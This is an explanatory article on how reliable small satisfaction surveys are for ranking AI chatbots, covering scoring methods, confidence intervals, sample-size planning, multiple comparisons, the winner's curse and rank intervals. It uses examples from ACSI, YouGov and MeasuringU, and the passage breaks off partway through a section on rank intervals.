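# Reliability of small user satisfaction surveys that rank generative AI models

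## What is a satisfaction ranking of AI systems, and how is one made?

A satisfaction ranking of AI systems is a list that orders chatbots, image generators or speech systems by how content people are with them. Market-research firms, academics and technology websites compile these lists. The people who give their opinions, called raters, may be users answering a questionnaire or paid members of a test panel. A satisfaction ranking is meant to show whether people like what they get, whereas automated tests, called benchmarks, measure how many exam questions or programming tasks a model gets right.

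Rankings from 2025 and 2026 differ on which system leads. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which has scored US companies since 1994, ranked Google's Gemini first in *Americans Are Split on AI* (2026). A YouGov poll of British users put Anthropic's Claude first, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek practically level. Walker (2026) reported in *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever* that readers of the technology site Android Authority chose Gemini by a wide margin.

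| Survey | Sample | Question | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSI, March 2026 | 2,711 US adults, 44% of them recent AI users | Three questions on satisfaction with an AI platform, combined into a score from 0 to 100 | Gemini (76) |
| YouGov, March to July 2026, via TechRadar | Current and former users in the UK | Happy or unhappy with the tool | Claude (net score 56.2) |
| Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | 388 responses, mainly from online technology communities; 237 in the satisfaction analysis | Satisfaction with each platform used, from 1 to 5 | Claude (3.80), ChatGPT and DeepSeek (3.78 each) |
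| Android Authority, June 2026, via Walker | Over 2,000 reader votes | Which assistant do you prefer? | Gemini (71.5% of votes) |

These results can all be correct, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. YouGov's own rankings for the same five months have two different winners. In its *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), which covers preference, 30.0% of British AI users prefer ChatGPT and only 4.3% prefer Claude. A tool that few people know can rank low on preference and still satisfy most of the people who have tried it.

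### User surveys, panel tests and blind votes

In a user survey, researchers ask people about a product they already use. All four surveys in the table are user surveys, though Android Authority's fits the definition only loosely because its readers picked a favourite instead of scoring what they use. A user survey estimates the average satisfaction of a product's own users at the time. The product here includes the price, the interface and the phone that the assistant came with, as well as the model that writes the answers. One Android Authority reader preferred Gemini because of its integration with a Samsung phone and wearables, and the cloud storage in the subscription.

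Each system in a user survey is also rated by its own users, who chose it and stayed with it. People who dislike a product tend to leave, so the average rating from those who remain overstates satisfaction among everyone who has tried it. Awan and colleagues suspected this effect in their data because people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it. YouGov includes some of the people who left by putting its satisfaction question to former as well as current users, according to Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*

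In a panel test, researchers choose a set of items (prompts, sentences or tasks), collect an output from every system for each item, and have a panel of raters score the outputs. In the classic example, synthetic speech, listeners hear the same sentences in several artificial voices and grade each recording. The test estimates the average quality of each system's outputs on those items, as judged by that panel. If the same people score every system, differences between the products' customers don't affect the comparison. But the test is somewhat artificial, because panel members usually did not write the prompts and have no use for the answers, and grading ten-second clips is different from using a voice for six months.

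In a blind vote, a person sees answers from two unnamed systems to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors bring their own prompts. The votes estimate the probability that a visitor to the site will prefer system A's answer to system B's on the sort of prompt that visitors write. They only compare the two systems, so an answer can win even if both are bad. Awan and colleagues add that such votes concern single answers or short conversations, so they don't reflect pricing, interface design or reliability over extended use.

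A user survey and a blind vote can rank different systems first, partly because they cover different mixes of tasks. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users in June 2026 and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, but Claude accounted for a third of coding tasks. Claude's score in a user survey therefore probably depends on how well it writes code, which would matter much less in a vote on recipes and travel plans.

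Average scores and head-to-head votes can rank systems differently even when the raters and items are the same. Suppose that on three prompts system A's answers earn 4, 4 and 1 points out of 5, while system B's earn 3, 3 and 5. A wins two of the three head-to-head comparisons, but B has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.00. Which system is better depends on how much an occasional terrible answer matters, and collecting more data won't settle that.

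### From answers to a score

Suppose 100 raters use the same assistant and answer one question on a five-point scale. Of these, 25 are extremely satisfied (5 points), 40 satisfied (4), 20 neutral (3), 10 dissatisfied (2) and 5 extremely dissatisfied (1).

The mean score is the sum of the points divided by the number of raters, here 3.70. The top-box share is the percentage who chose the highest point of the scale, here 25%. The net score is the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, here 65 minus 15, or +50. Pollsters differ in which answers they count as favourable or unfavourable, so readers need to know the rule behind a net score. Awan and colleagues counted only "extremely satisfied" as favourable, which would give the same 100 answers a net score of +10.

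Four other measures turn up often enough to need a definition:

- The Net Promoter Score (NPS) comes from one question, how likely the rater is to recommend the product, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. Answers of 7 and 8 count only in the total. The score runs from −100 to +100.
- The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a questionnaire of ten statements about how easy a system is to use, half of them positive and half negative. Raters mark their agreement from 1 to 5. Researchers convert each answer to between 0 and 4 points, reversing the negative statements, then add up the points and multiply by 2.5. The result lies between 0 and 100 but is not a percentage, and it concerns usability more than satisfaction as a whole.
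- The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of ratings on a five-point quality scale from bad to excellent. Researchers use it mostly for speech.
- The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a system wins. Sites that collect blind votes often convert wins and losses into points on a scale borrowed from chess, the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%.

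All of these are estimates. If a different 100 users had answered, the mean might have been 3.6 or 3.8. The standard error is the typical distance between one survey's estimate and the average estimate from repeating the survey endlessly. For a mean from a simple random sample, it equals the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread) divided by the square root of the number of raters. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.1, so the standard error is 1.1 divided by 10, or 0.11. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many raters.

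A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 3.48 to 3.92. Over many repeated surveys, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. Some researchers prefer 90% intervals, which are narrower. The research group Epoch AI, working with the polling firm Ipsos in spring 2026, estimated from the first of three survey waves that 3.0% of US adults had used Claude in the past week, with a 90% interval from 2.4% to 3.6%.

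Opinion pollsters usually report a margin of error, which is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a margin of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for a sample of 5,119. This margin covers chance variation from random sampling, but not errors from sampling the wrong people or asking leading questions.

### The ACSI survey of AI platforms

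ACSI's ranking is a good example of how one is made, because ACSI has published more about its method than most compilers have. It conducts about 200,000 interviews a year, covering more than 400 companies. According to ACSI's *Building the Cross-Industry Index*, staff contact people at random by email, ask which products they have recently bought or used and from which company, and record each interview under that company. ACSI first included AI platforms in March 2026, when it surveyed 2,711 US adults, and released the results on 16 April.

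The score comes from three questions, each on a scale from 1 to 10. As ACSI (2005) set them out in a methodology report, raters give their overall satisfaction, then how far the product fell short of or exceeded their expectations, then how it compares with their ideal product of that type. ACSI's *The Science of Customer Satisfaction* still describes the score as a weighted average of three questions. ACSI estimates the weights with proprietary software; in 2005 it chose them so that the score would track customers' loyalty and their tolerance of price rises as closely as possible. A simple conversion then stretches the 1-to-10 average over a range from 0 to 100:

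score = (weighted average answer − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

If the weights are equal, a rater who answers 8, 7 and 7 has an average of 7.33, which converts to a score of about 70. ACSI calculated that combining several questions improved precision by 22% on average over a single question. Because one of the questions is about expectations, the score also depends partly on what raters expected. If two people get the same service from a chatbot, the one who expected less will give the higher answer to that question.

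Gemini scored 76, Microsoft's Copilot 74, Claude and ChatGPT 73, and xAI's Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity 71. The average was 73, the same as for energy utilities. Under the formula, a score of 76 corresponds to an average answer of 7.84 on the original ten-point scale, 73 to 7.57 and 71 to 7.39, so first and last place are less than half a point apart on that scale.

ACSI also published scores by type of subscription. Among paying users, Gemini scored 82, ChatGPT 80, Copilot and Grok 79, Claude 76 and Perplexity 74, which moves ChatGPT up to second place and Claude down to fifth. The scores for "basic" users are identical to the overall scores on all six platforms. This is possible if very few raters paid. ChatGPT scored 80 among paying users and 73 among the rest, so its overall score can round to 73 only if fewer than about one rater in seven paid. In that case, the paying users'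 scores rest on very small groups. Or the chart's "basic" bars may be the overall scores under the wrong label.

Differences in users' ages also complicate the ranking. Gen Z users gave an average score of 69, against 74 in every older generation. That five-point gap is as large as the one between Gemini and Perplexity. ACSI also found that younger people are more likely to use Grok and ChatGPT, while older users favour Gemini and Copilot. Some of Gemini's lead may therefore come from having older users, but it is hard to tell how much because ACSI published no age-adjusted scores.

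How many people rated each platform? ACSI did not publish the number, either in the full report or in the press release, ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), or on its benchmark page, ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026). The headline figure of 2,711 is certainly not it, since 56% of those adults had no recent experience with any AI platform. That leaves about 1,190 people who could rate one. (The two documents also disagree on how often these people use AI: 61% several times a day in the report, but only 52% at least once a day in the press release, which cannot both be right.)

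If each of the 1,190 respondents rated one platform and ACSI spread them evenly, every platform had about 200 raters. If they instead rated their main assistant, and their habits matched those of the users in Zou's survey, about 690 rated ChatGPT and 300 rated Gemini, leaving about 200 for the other four platforms, or around 50 each. Usage figures also suggest that some platforms had few raters. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 6% of US adults ever use Claude, which would be about 160 people in a sample of 2,711, and not all of them would be recent users. ACSI may have evened out the groups on purpose. *The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI)* (Hult and Morgeson, 2023) describes ACSI's interviewing as stratified, meaning that researchers divide customers into groups and sample from each. There is no public information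 on whether ACSI did this for AI platforms.

ACSI published no margin of error for the AI scores either. The nearest substitute is in its 2005 methodology report, which gave a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points for a typical service company, when ACSI still recruited most raters by telephone. With that precision, Gemini's interval would run from 73.5 to 78.5 and Copilot's from 71.5 to 76.5. A platform with a quarter of the usual number of raters would have an interval of plus or minus 5 points, twice as wide, and the first and last platforms are 5 points apart.

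## How much of the gap between two systems can be chance?

A survey of two equally good systems will almost always score one of them higher, because each score depends on which people happened to answer. With small samples, the top-scoring system is often not the best one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tried eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets on 120 tickets, then drew 20 of those tickets at random, 5,000 times over. In 43% of the draws, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best prompt on the full set.

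Ratings from people vary in the same way. In *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement*, Swacha, Radliński and colleagues (2025) had 231 students in Poland, Portugal and Germany rate ChatGPT on the System Usability Scale, where it scored 75.7. They then drew 10,000 random samples of each of several sizes from these answers. Scores from samples of 10 students differed from the full-group score by 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.8 for samples of 50 and 1.3 for samples of 100. The average difference falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as the standard error formula predicts. These differences also imply that individual students' scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

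### Intervals for a single score

In the earlier example, 100 raters gave a mean of 3.70 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the 95% interval was 3.48 to 3.92. With fewer raters, the standard deviation is a less reliable estimate, so statisticians replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, which is 2.09 for 20 raters and 2.26 for 10.

For a percentage p, written as a fraction, the standard error with n raters is

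standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In the example, 25 of the 100 raters chose the top of the scale. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, and the textbook interval runs from 16.5% to 33.5%. The formula for this interval is unreliable when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 19 of 20 raters are satisfied, the interval extends to 105%. If all 20 are satisfied, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even though 20 satisfied raters are not enough to show that every user is satisfied.

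The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every possible true percentage that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where each standard error comes from the true percentage under consideration and not from the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives, with z = 1.96,

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Using the Wilson interval is close to adding two satisfied and two dissatisfied raters to the sample. For 25 satisfied raters out of 100, it runs from 17.5% to 34.3%, hardly different from the textbook interval. For 19 out of 20 it runs from 76.4% to 99.1%, and for 20 out of 20 from 83.9% to 100%.

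A net score is the mean of answers coded as +1 (favourable), 0 (neutral) and −1 (unfavourable). Both +1 and −1 square to 1, so the average squared code is the favourable share p₊ plus the unfavourable share p₋. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance of a single answer, and dividing by n gives the variance of the score:

variance of the net score = (p₊ + p₋ − net²) ÷ n

If 65% of 100 raters answer favourably and 15% unfavourably, the net score is +50 and its variance is (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.0055. The standard error is the square root of this, 7.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from about +35 to +65. The favourable share has a margin of only 9 points either way, so a 10-point gap between two net scores is weaker evidence of a real difference than a 10-point gap between two favourable shares.

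### Testing the gap itself

Readers often compare two intervals by eye and call the systems tied if the ranges overlap. This is too strict. Suppose a second system, also with 100 raters and a standard deviation of 1.1, has a mean of 4.06. Its interval, 3.84 to 4.28, overlaps the first system's 3.48 to 3.92. But the standard error of the gap is

√(0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.156

The standard error of the gap is less than the 0.22 you would get by adding the two systems' standard errors, because the two samples are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. The interval for the gap of 0.36 runs from 0.06 to 0.66. It excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, which means two equally good systems would produce a gap this large in fewer than one survey in 20.

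If two systems' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the gap between them is significant, but the gap can also be significant when the intervals do overlap. When the standard errors are equal, requiring no overlap is equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level.

If ACSI's scores for AI platforms are as precise as a typical ACSI score was in 2005, the 90% interval for Gemini (76) just touches the interval for the last-placed platforms (71). Yet the 5-point gap is 2.3 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large between two platforms whose users were equally satisfied only about 2% of the time. The probability is higher here because the comparison picks out the top and bottom of six platforms. Gemini's 2-point lead over Copilot is less than one standard error.

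A gap that is not significant doesn't show that two systems are equal. *Beyond "non-significant" results* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers decide what gap would be too small to matter and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If they choose 0.2 points, they can call two systems equivalent when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. With 100 raters per system and a standard deviation of 1.1, the interval is 0.51 points wide, so it would not fit in that range even if the measured gap were zero.

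### How many raters a gap needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that four surveys in five would detect the gap if it exists. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that this requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and in 80% of surveys it falls short of the true gap by no more than 0.84 standard errors, which gives the total of 2.8.

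With n raters for each system and the same variance in both groups, the squared standard error of the gap is 2 × variance ÷ n. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of raters for each system:

n = 2 × 2.8² × variance ÷ gap² ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ gap²

The table applies this to ratings on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1. The last column assumes that the same people rate both systems, with a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two ratings.

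| True gap | Separate raters, for each system | Same raters for both systems, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 196 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 785 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | about 19,600 |

The last row is the gap between Claude and ChatGPT in Awan and colleagues' survey, which had 237 people in its satisfaction analysis.

Using the same raters helps because some people are generous to every system and others are harsh. Subtracting each person's rating of one system from their rating of the other cancels this tendency. The variance of these differences is 2 × variance × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two ratings. For a gap of 0.2, 196 people who rate both systems can give as precise a comparison as 784 who each rate one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, explain the same benefit for AI models that answer the same test questions,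 and warn that a negative correlation would make the comparison noisier. A panel test can easily have everyone rate both systems, but a user survey can do this only with people who use both products, and they may not be typical of either product's users.

For votes between two answers, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5 ÷ √n. The same reasoning then gives

n = 1.96 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²

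Distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from chance takes about 196 votes, and 55% takes about 784. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead takes about 100 votes, but a 10-point lead, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, takes about 9,500. All these figures require that each vote or pair of ratings come from a different person, since repeated answers from one person add less information.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) reached similar numbers by simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They assumed a true preference, generated thousands of artificial surveys and calculated power as the share that passed the significance test. If 65% of people prefer one system, a survey of 100 people has a power of over 80%, while a survey of 25 has about 30%. Simulation also works for designs that are too complicated for a formula.

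Swacha and colleagues trace the popular rule that 12 users are enough for a usability questionnaire to a study by Tullis and Stetson. Samples of 12 were enough to identify the better of two websites in that study, but the websites scored about 50 and 73 on the System Usability Scale. With a standard deviation of 16, the formula gives a sample size of only about 8 people per website to detect a gap that large, compared with about 160 for a gap of 5 points and about 450 for 3 points.

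Deciding what gap to plan for is the hard part. A small pilot survey is a poor guide because its estimate is noisy and researchers are most likely to follow up a pilot that found a large gap. Gelman and Carlin recommend using evidence from outside the study, such as earlier surveys of similar products, and trying a range of plausible gaps.

### The MeasuringU survey

In January and February 2025, the user-research company MeasuringU surveyed 153 members of a US panel about AI chatbots; 54 rated ChatGPT, 49 rated Claude and 50 rated Gemini. *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)* (Lewis and Sauro, 2025) reported results for the Net Promoter Score (NPS), the System Usability Scale (SUS) and the UX-Lite, which asks whether the product is easy to use and whether its features meet the user's needs. The products ranked in a different order on each questionnaire.

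| Questionnaire | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPS | Claude (43) | Gemini (between 39 and 43) | ChatGPT (39) |
| SUS | Gemini (81.5) | Claude (77 to 79, from its grade of B+) | ChatGPT (74 to 77, from its grade of B) |
| UX-Lite | Gemini (84.5) | ChatGPT (81.5) | Claude (77.3) |

Claude came first on one questionnaire and last on another. Whether chance could explain this depends partly on the margins of error. The NPS is a net score, so its margin depends on how the answers split. If 55% of Claude's raters were favourable and 12% unfavourable, the variance is (0.67 − 0.43²) ÷ 49, which gives a standard error of 10 points and a 95% margin of about ±20 points. The most extreme splits that produce a score of 43 have margins of ±14 and ±25 points. ChatGPT's margin is also about ±20 points under a similar split.

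The standard error of the gap is then about 14 points, so the interval for Claude's 4-point lead runs from 24 points behind to 32 points ahead. If the two products had the same true NPS, more than three-quarters of surveys this size would still show a gap of 4 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 4 points with 80% power would take about 5,000 raters per product.

Lewis and Sauro correctly reported that the NPS differences were not significant. They based this partly on the overlap between the intervals. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference, but the gap here is so small that a proper test does not find one either. They also described the scores as similar, which the survey is too small to establish, since its results are also compatible with a 20-point lead for Claude.

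When products' true scores are close, chance largely decides their order, and each questionnaire has its own chance errors. These errors are related because the same people filled in all three questionnaires, and someone who loves Claude will tend to rate it higher on each. But the relation is fairly loose. If a person's scores on two questionnaires have a correlation of 0.6, the two questionnaires will rank two equally good products in opposite orders about 30% of the time, and three products make three pairs that can switch places. Some of the disagreement may also be real, since people can recommend a chatbot that they find slightly awkward to use, but with about 50 raters per product, it's hard to know how much.

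Gemini's 7.2-point lead over Claude on the UX-Lite was the only significant gap in nine comparisons of overall scores (three pairs of products on three questionnaires). Its p-value, the probability that two equal products would produce a gap at least that large, was .05. This implies a standard error of about 3.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 14. One significant result in nine would not be surprising even if all the products were equally good.

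The three groups of users also differed. On a ten-item checklist of technical activities, Claude's raters averaged 7.0, Gemini's 5.8 and ChatGPT's 4.7. Differences like these can raise or lower a score, and the confidence intervals don't account for them.

### Why significant gaps are often too large

In a survey the size of MeasuringU's, a gap on the UX-Lite has to reach about 7.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is smaller than that, any significant result will overestimate it. For example, if the true gap is 3 points, a significant result will be at least 2.4 times the true gap.

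Gelman and Carlin quantify this problem by assuming a true gap based on outside evidence, imagining the survey repeated many times, and looking only at the significant results. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the estimated gap in these results divided by the true gap. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of these results that favour the wrong system. The next table applies their formulas to the comparison of Gemini and Claude, using the standard error of 3.7 points.

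| True gap | Power | Average gap among significant results | Significant results with the wrong leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 8.7 points | 22% |
| 3 points | 13% | 9.0 points | 2% |
| 5 points | 28% | 9.5 points | 0.2% |
| 10 points | 78% | 11.4 points | almost none |

The average significant gap is about 9 points whether the true gap is 1, 3 or 5, so the size of a significant gap is a poor guide to the true gap. A true gap of about 3 points is plausible, because ACSI put Gemini 3 points above Claude in 2026, also on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is imperfect because ACSI asked different questions a year later, but if the true UX-Lite gap was similar, significant results from MeasuringU's design would exaggerate it threefold on average.

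Gelman and Carlin's own example is a study of the 2012 US presidential election that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle. Polls showed that support for Barack Obama had varied by only 7 points over the entire campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. The standard error was 8.1 points. With a true difference of 2 points, the study would have a power of 6%, its significant results would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would be in the wrong direction. In general, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and results in the wrong direction become a problem when it is below 10%. At 80% power, significant results are only 12% too large on average.

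When few people vote between two answers, a significant result can also exaggerate the gap between the systems. In Card and colleagues' example, 65% of people prefer one system. With 25 voters, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the same system. When the better system wins significantly, it gets 76% of the votes on average.

To see how common weak designs were in research on language technology, Card and colleagues also collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference in the field. Three people rated each item in 57% of the experiments, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. In simulations based on several large sets of ratings, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power to detect only gaps of at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale when ratings varied by a typical amount. Even with unusually consistent ratings,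 detecting a gap of 0.2 points took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items. There is little sign that attention to uncertainty has since become routine. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

The exaggeration comes from selection. A well-run survey is right on average over all the results it might produce, but the results that pass the significance test are the ones that overstate the gap. A company that publicises only its clear wins selects in the same way.

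Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these error rates help little with either planning a study or interpreting its results. They would replace the Type S error rate with a test of whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. They would replace the exaggeration ratio with either an estimate adjusted for bias or the critical effect size, which is the smallest measured effect that could have been significant. Gelman replied to an earlier version of the criticism in Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. He said that he rarely uses the calculations himself, because he rarely selects results by significance, but that he still recommends them to researchers who do.

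For a satisfaction survey, the choice makes little practical difference. MeasuringU's critical gap between Gemini and Claude was about 7 points on the UX-Lite, so any significant observed gap would be large, whatever the true gap was.

### Which intervals hold up in small samples

The formulas so far are approximations that improve as samples grow. An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it can fall well short of 95%. To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 yes-or-no results. Even with 100 results, the textbook interval for a percentage had coverage of only 92.5%. The Wilson interval did well at all four sizes, as did a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every percentage as equally plausible and then updates on the data.

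Arawjo compared more methods, using samples of 15 to 100. The textbook formula did so badly partly because the simulations included many extreme percentages, such as 2% and 98%.

| Data | Interval | Average coverage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Percentage | Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Mean on a five-point scale | Bootstrap | 93.5% | 83.4% |
| Mean on a five-point scale | Ordinary t interval | 94.7% | 92.7% |
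| Mean on a five-point scale | Logit-t | 95.6% | 93.8% |

For average ratings, the ordinary t interval is nearly as good as the best method, but for percentages it is worth switching to the Wilson interval. The logit-t interval is calculated on a stretched rating scale with no end points and then converted back, so it can't go below 1 or above 5. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the survey's answers. It is popular, but Arawjo found that the usual versions understate uncertainty in small samples, as did Bowyer and colleagues.

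Arawjo built the recommendations into evalstats, a free software package that picks an interval to suit the data and reports no statistics for samples below 15. Its main limitation for user surveys is that Arawjo validated its intervals for the gap between two systems only when the same raters or items are used for both, while most user surveys compare separate groups.

For percentages from separate groups, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing thousands of plausible true values for each system from the Bayesian calculation and taking the differences between the systems. Suppose 40 of 50 users are satisfied with one assistant and 34 of 50 with another. The interval for the 12-point gap runs from about −5 to +28, so the gap is not significant. Based on the same draws, the probability that the first assistant is truly better is about 91%. That sounds much more decisive, but it comes from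 the same 100 people and depends on treating all percentages as equally plausible at the start. For average ratings, an ordinary t interval for the gap is a sensible choice because it works well for a single mean, though Arawjo did not validate it for separate groups.

Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the best method for yes-or-no answers when the same raters judge both systems. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian interval that takes the pairing into account. In Arawjo's simulations, that interval's worst-case coverage was 89.0%, compared with 91.7% for the simpler Bonett–Price interval, which evalstats uses.

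## Why is a ranking less certain than the scores behind it?

Suppose seven chatbots are equally good, and 45 people rate each of them on a five-point scale, with each chatbot's ratings having a standard deviation of 1 point. Each mean rating has a standard error of 0.15 points, so the highest and lowest means will differ by about 0.40 points on average through chance alone. In a published table, this would look like a real ranking. If someone repeats the survey with new raters, the same chatbot will come first only one time in seven.

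A system's score depends only on its own ratings, but its rank also depends on the other systems' scores. When scores are close together, a small error can move a system a long way up or down the ranking. In ACSI's ranking of AI platforms, ChatGPT scored 73 and shared third place. Two more points would have put it second, and two fewer would have tied it for last.

### Testing every pair

A ranking of K systems makes a claim about every pair of them, and there are K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Three systems form 3 pairs, seven form 21 and twenty form 190. If a researcher tests each pair at the usual 5% level, false alarms accumulate. With seven equally good systems, 44% of surveys will contain at least one "significant" gap. (If the 21 tests were independent, it would be 66%, but they overlap because each system appears in six of them.)

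The 2% chance of a 5-point gap between ACSI's platforms applies only to two platforms picked in advance. Among six equally satisfying platforms measured with the same precision, the first and last would be at least 5 points apart about 18% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 21 pairs, a gap must be significant at the 0.24% level. In the example with 45 raters per system, this raises the smallest significant gap from 0.41 to 0.64 points. The correction also lowers statistical power. If an uncorrected test would detect a true gap in 80% of surveys, the corrected test would detect it in only about 41%, and getting back to 80% would take nearly twice as many raters.

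The Holm correction finds every difference that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the tests on three systems give p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0167, so only the first passes. Holm compares them with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 in turn, so all three pass. When most systems really are close, Holm usually stops early and finds few differences that Bonferroni misses.

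Smaller gaps can be significant when fewer comparisons are tested. A company that only compares its own chatbot with six rivals makes 6 comparisons instead of 21, and the smallest significant gap falls to 0.56 points under Bonferroni. But the company has to choose those comparisons before it sees the results. In the MeasuringU survey, the one significant gap out of nine had a p-value of .05, while Bonferroni would have required .0056.

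### The winner's curse

A system can come first because it is good or because it happened to get generous raters. Choosing the highest score favours both, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if the survey is unbiased for each system considered separately. This effect, called the winner's curse, resembles the exaggeration of statistically significant gaps, except that the winner is selected by rank rather than by significance.

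With the seven equal chatbots, the leader's score is 0.20 points too high on average, and it is too high in 99% of surveys. The leader's ordinary 95% confidence interval contains its true score in only 84% of surveys. The overestimate is smaller when one system is clearly better than the rest, because that system would have won anyway.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops a correction for overestimates of the top performer and applies it to a job-training experiment for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Training at the San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other sites showed little effect. The US Department of Labor then had 12 new sites copy the San Jose programme, and the estimated effect at those sites was −$1,135. In simulations based on the original experiment, the winning site's estimate was too high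 nearly 90% of the time.

The correction uses the fact that the leader must have scored at least as high as the runner-up, or it would not be the leader. Its score therefore comes from a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. Andrews and colleagues look for the true score μ that would put the observed score exactly at the median of this cut-off curve. If x is the leader's score, r the runner-up's, s the leader's standard error and Z a standard normal variable, μ is the solution of

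P(Z > (x − μ) ÷ s) = ½ × P(Z > (r − μ) ÷ s)

Suppose the leader scored 4.00 with a standard error of 0.15. If the runner-up scored 3.70, the leader's corrected score is 4.00 after rounding. If the runner-up scored 3.90, the corrected score is also 3.90, so the lead disappears. If the runner-up scored 3.98, the corrected score is 3.25, which is too low to be a believable best guess. The correction is very noisy in near-ties because a score just above the runner-up's is weak evidence about the leader's true value.

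For this reason, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method by default. It first computes a wide interval that allows for all the systems at once, then applies the correction only to true scores inside that interval. With seven systems, the hybrid estimate cannot fall more than 3.4 standard errors below the observed score, which is about 3.50 in the example. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals than earlier methods by adding randomness to the choice of winner. They list AI model leaderboards as one application.

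In the job-training case, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting its estimate for the winner's curse changed it by at most $3, so the curse alone can't explain the failure to replicate its success. The winner's curse could matter much more in a satisfaction survey where the top two chatbots are 0.02 points apart.

A more familiar approach is to choose the winner with half the raters and estimate its score from the other half. This removes the bias but makes the choice worse. In the job-training simulations, splitting the sample lowered the true benefit of the chosen site by over a quarter. If there is money for another survey, rating the winner again with new raters avoids this loss.

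A buyer can still choose the top scorer, but should expect it to be somewhat worse than its score indicates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the bias in the winner's score from regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. In the experiments it considers, choosing by the uncorrected scores consistently gave the lowest regret, however large the true differences were.

### Which places the data leave open

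A rank interval gives the set of places that the data leave open to a system. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build these intervals from the gaps between systems:

1. Estimate the gap for every pair, with its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each gap, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true gaps together in 95% of surveys.
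3. For each system, count how many others are definitely better and how many are definitely worse, meaning that the interval for the gap excludes zero.
4. The best possible place is one plus the number of better systems. The worst possible place is the total number of systems minus the number of worse ones.

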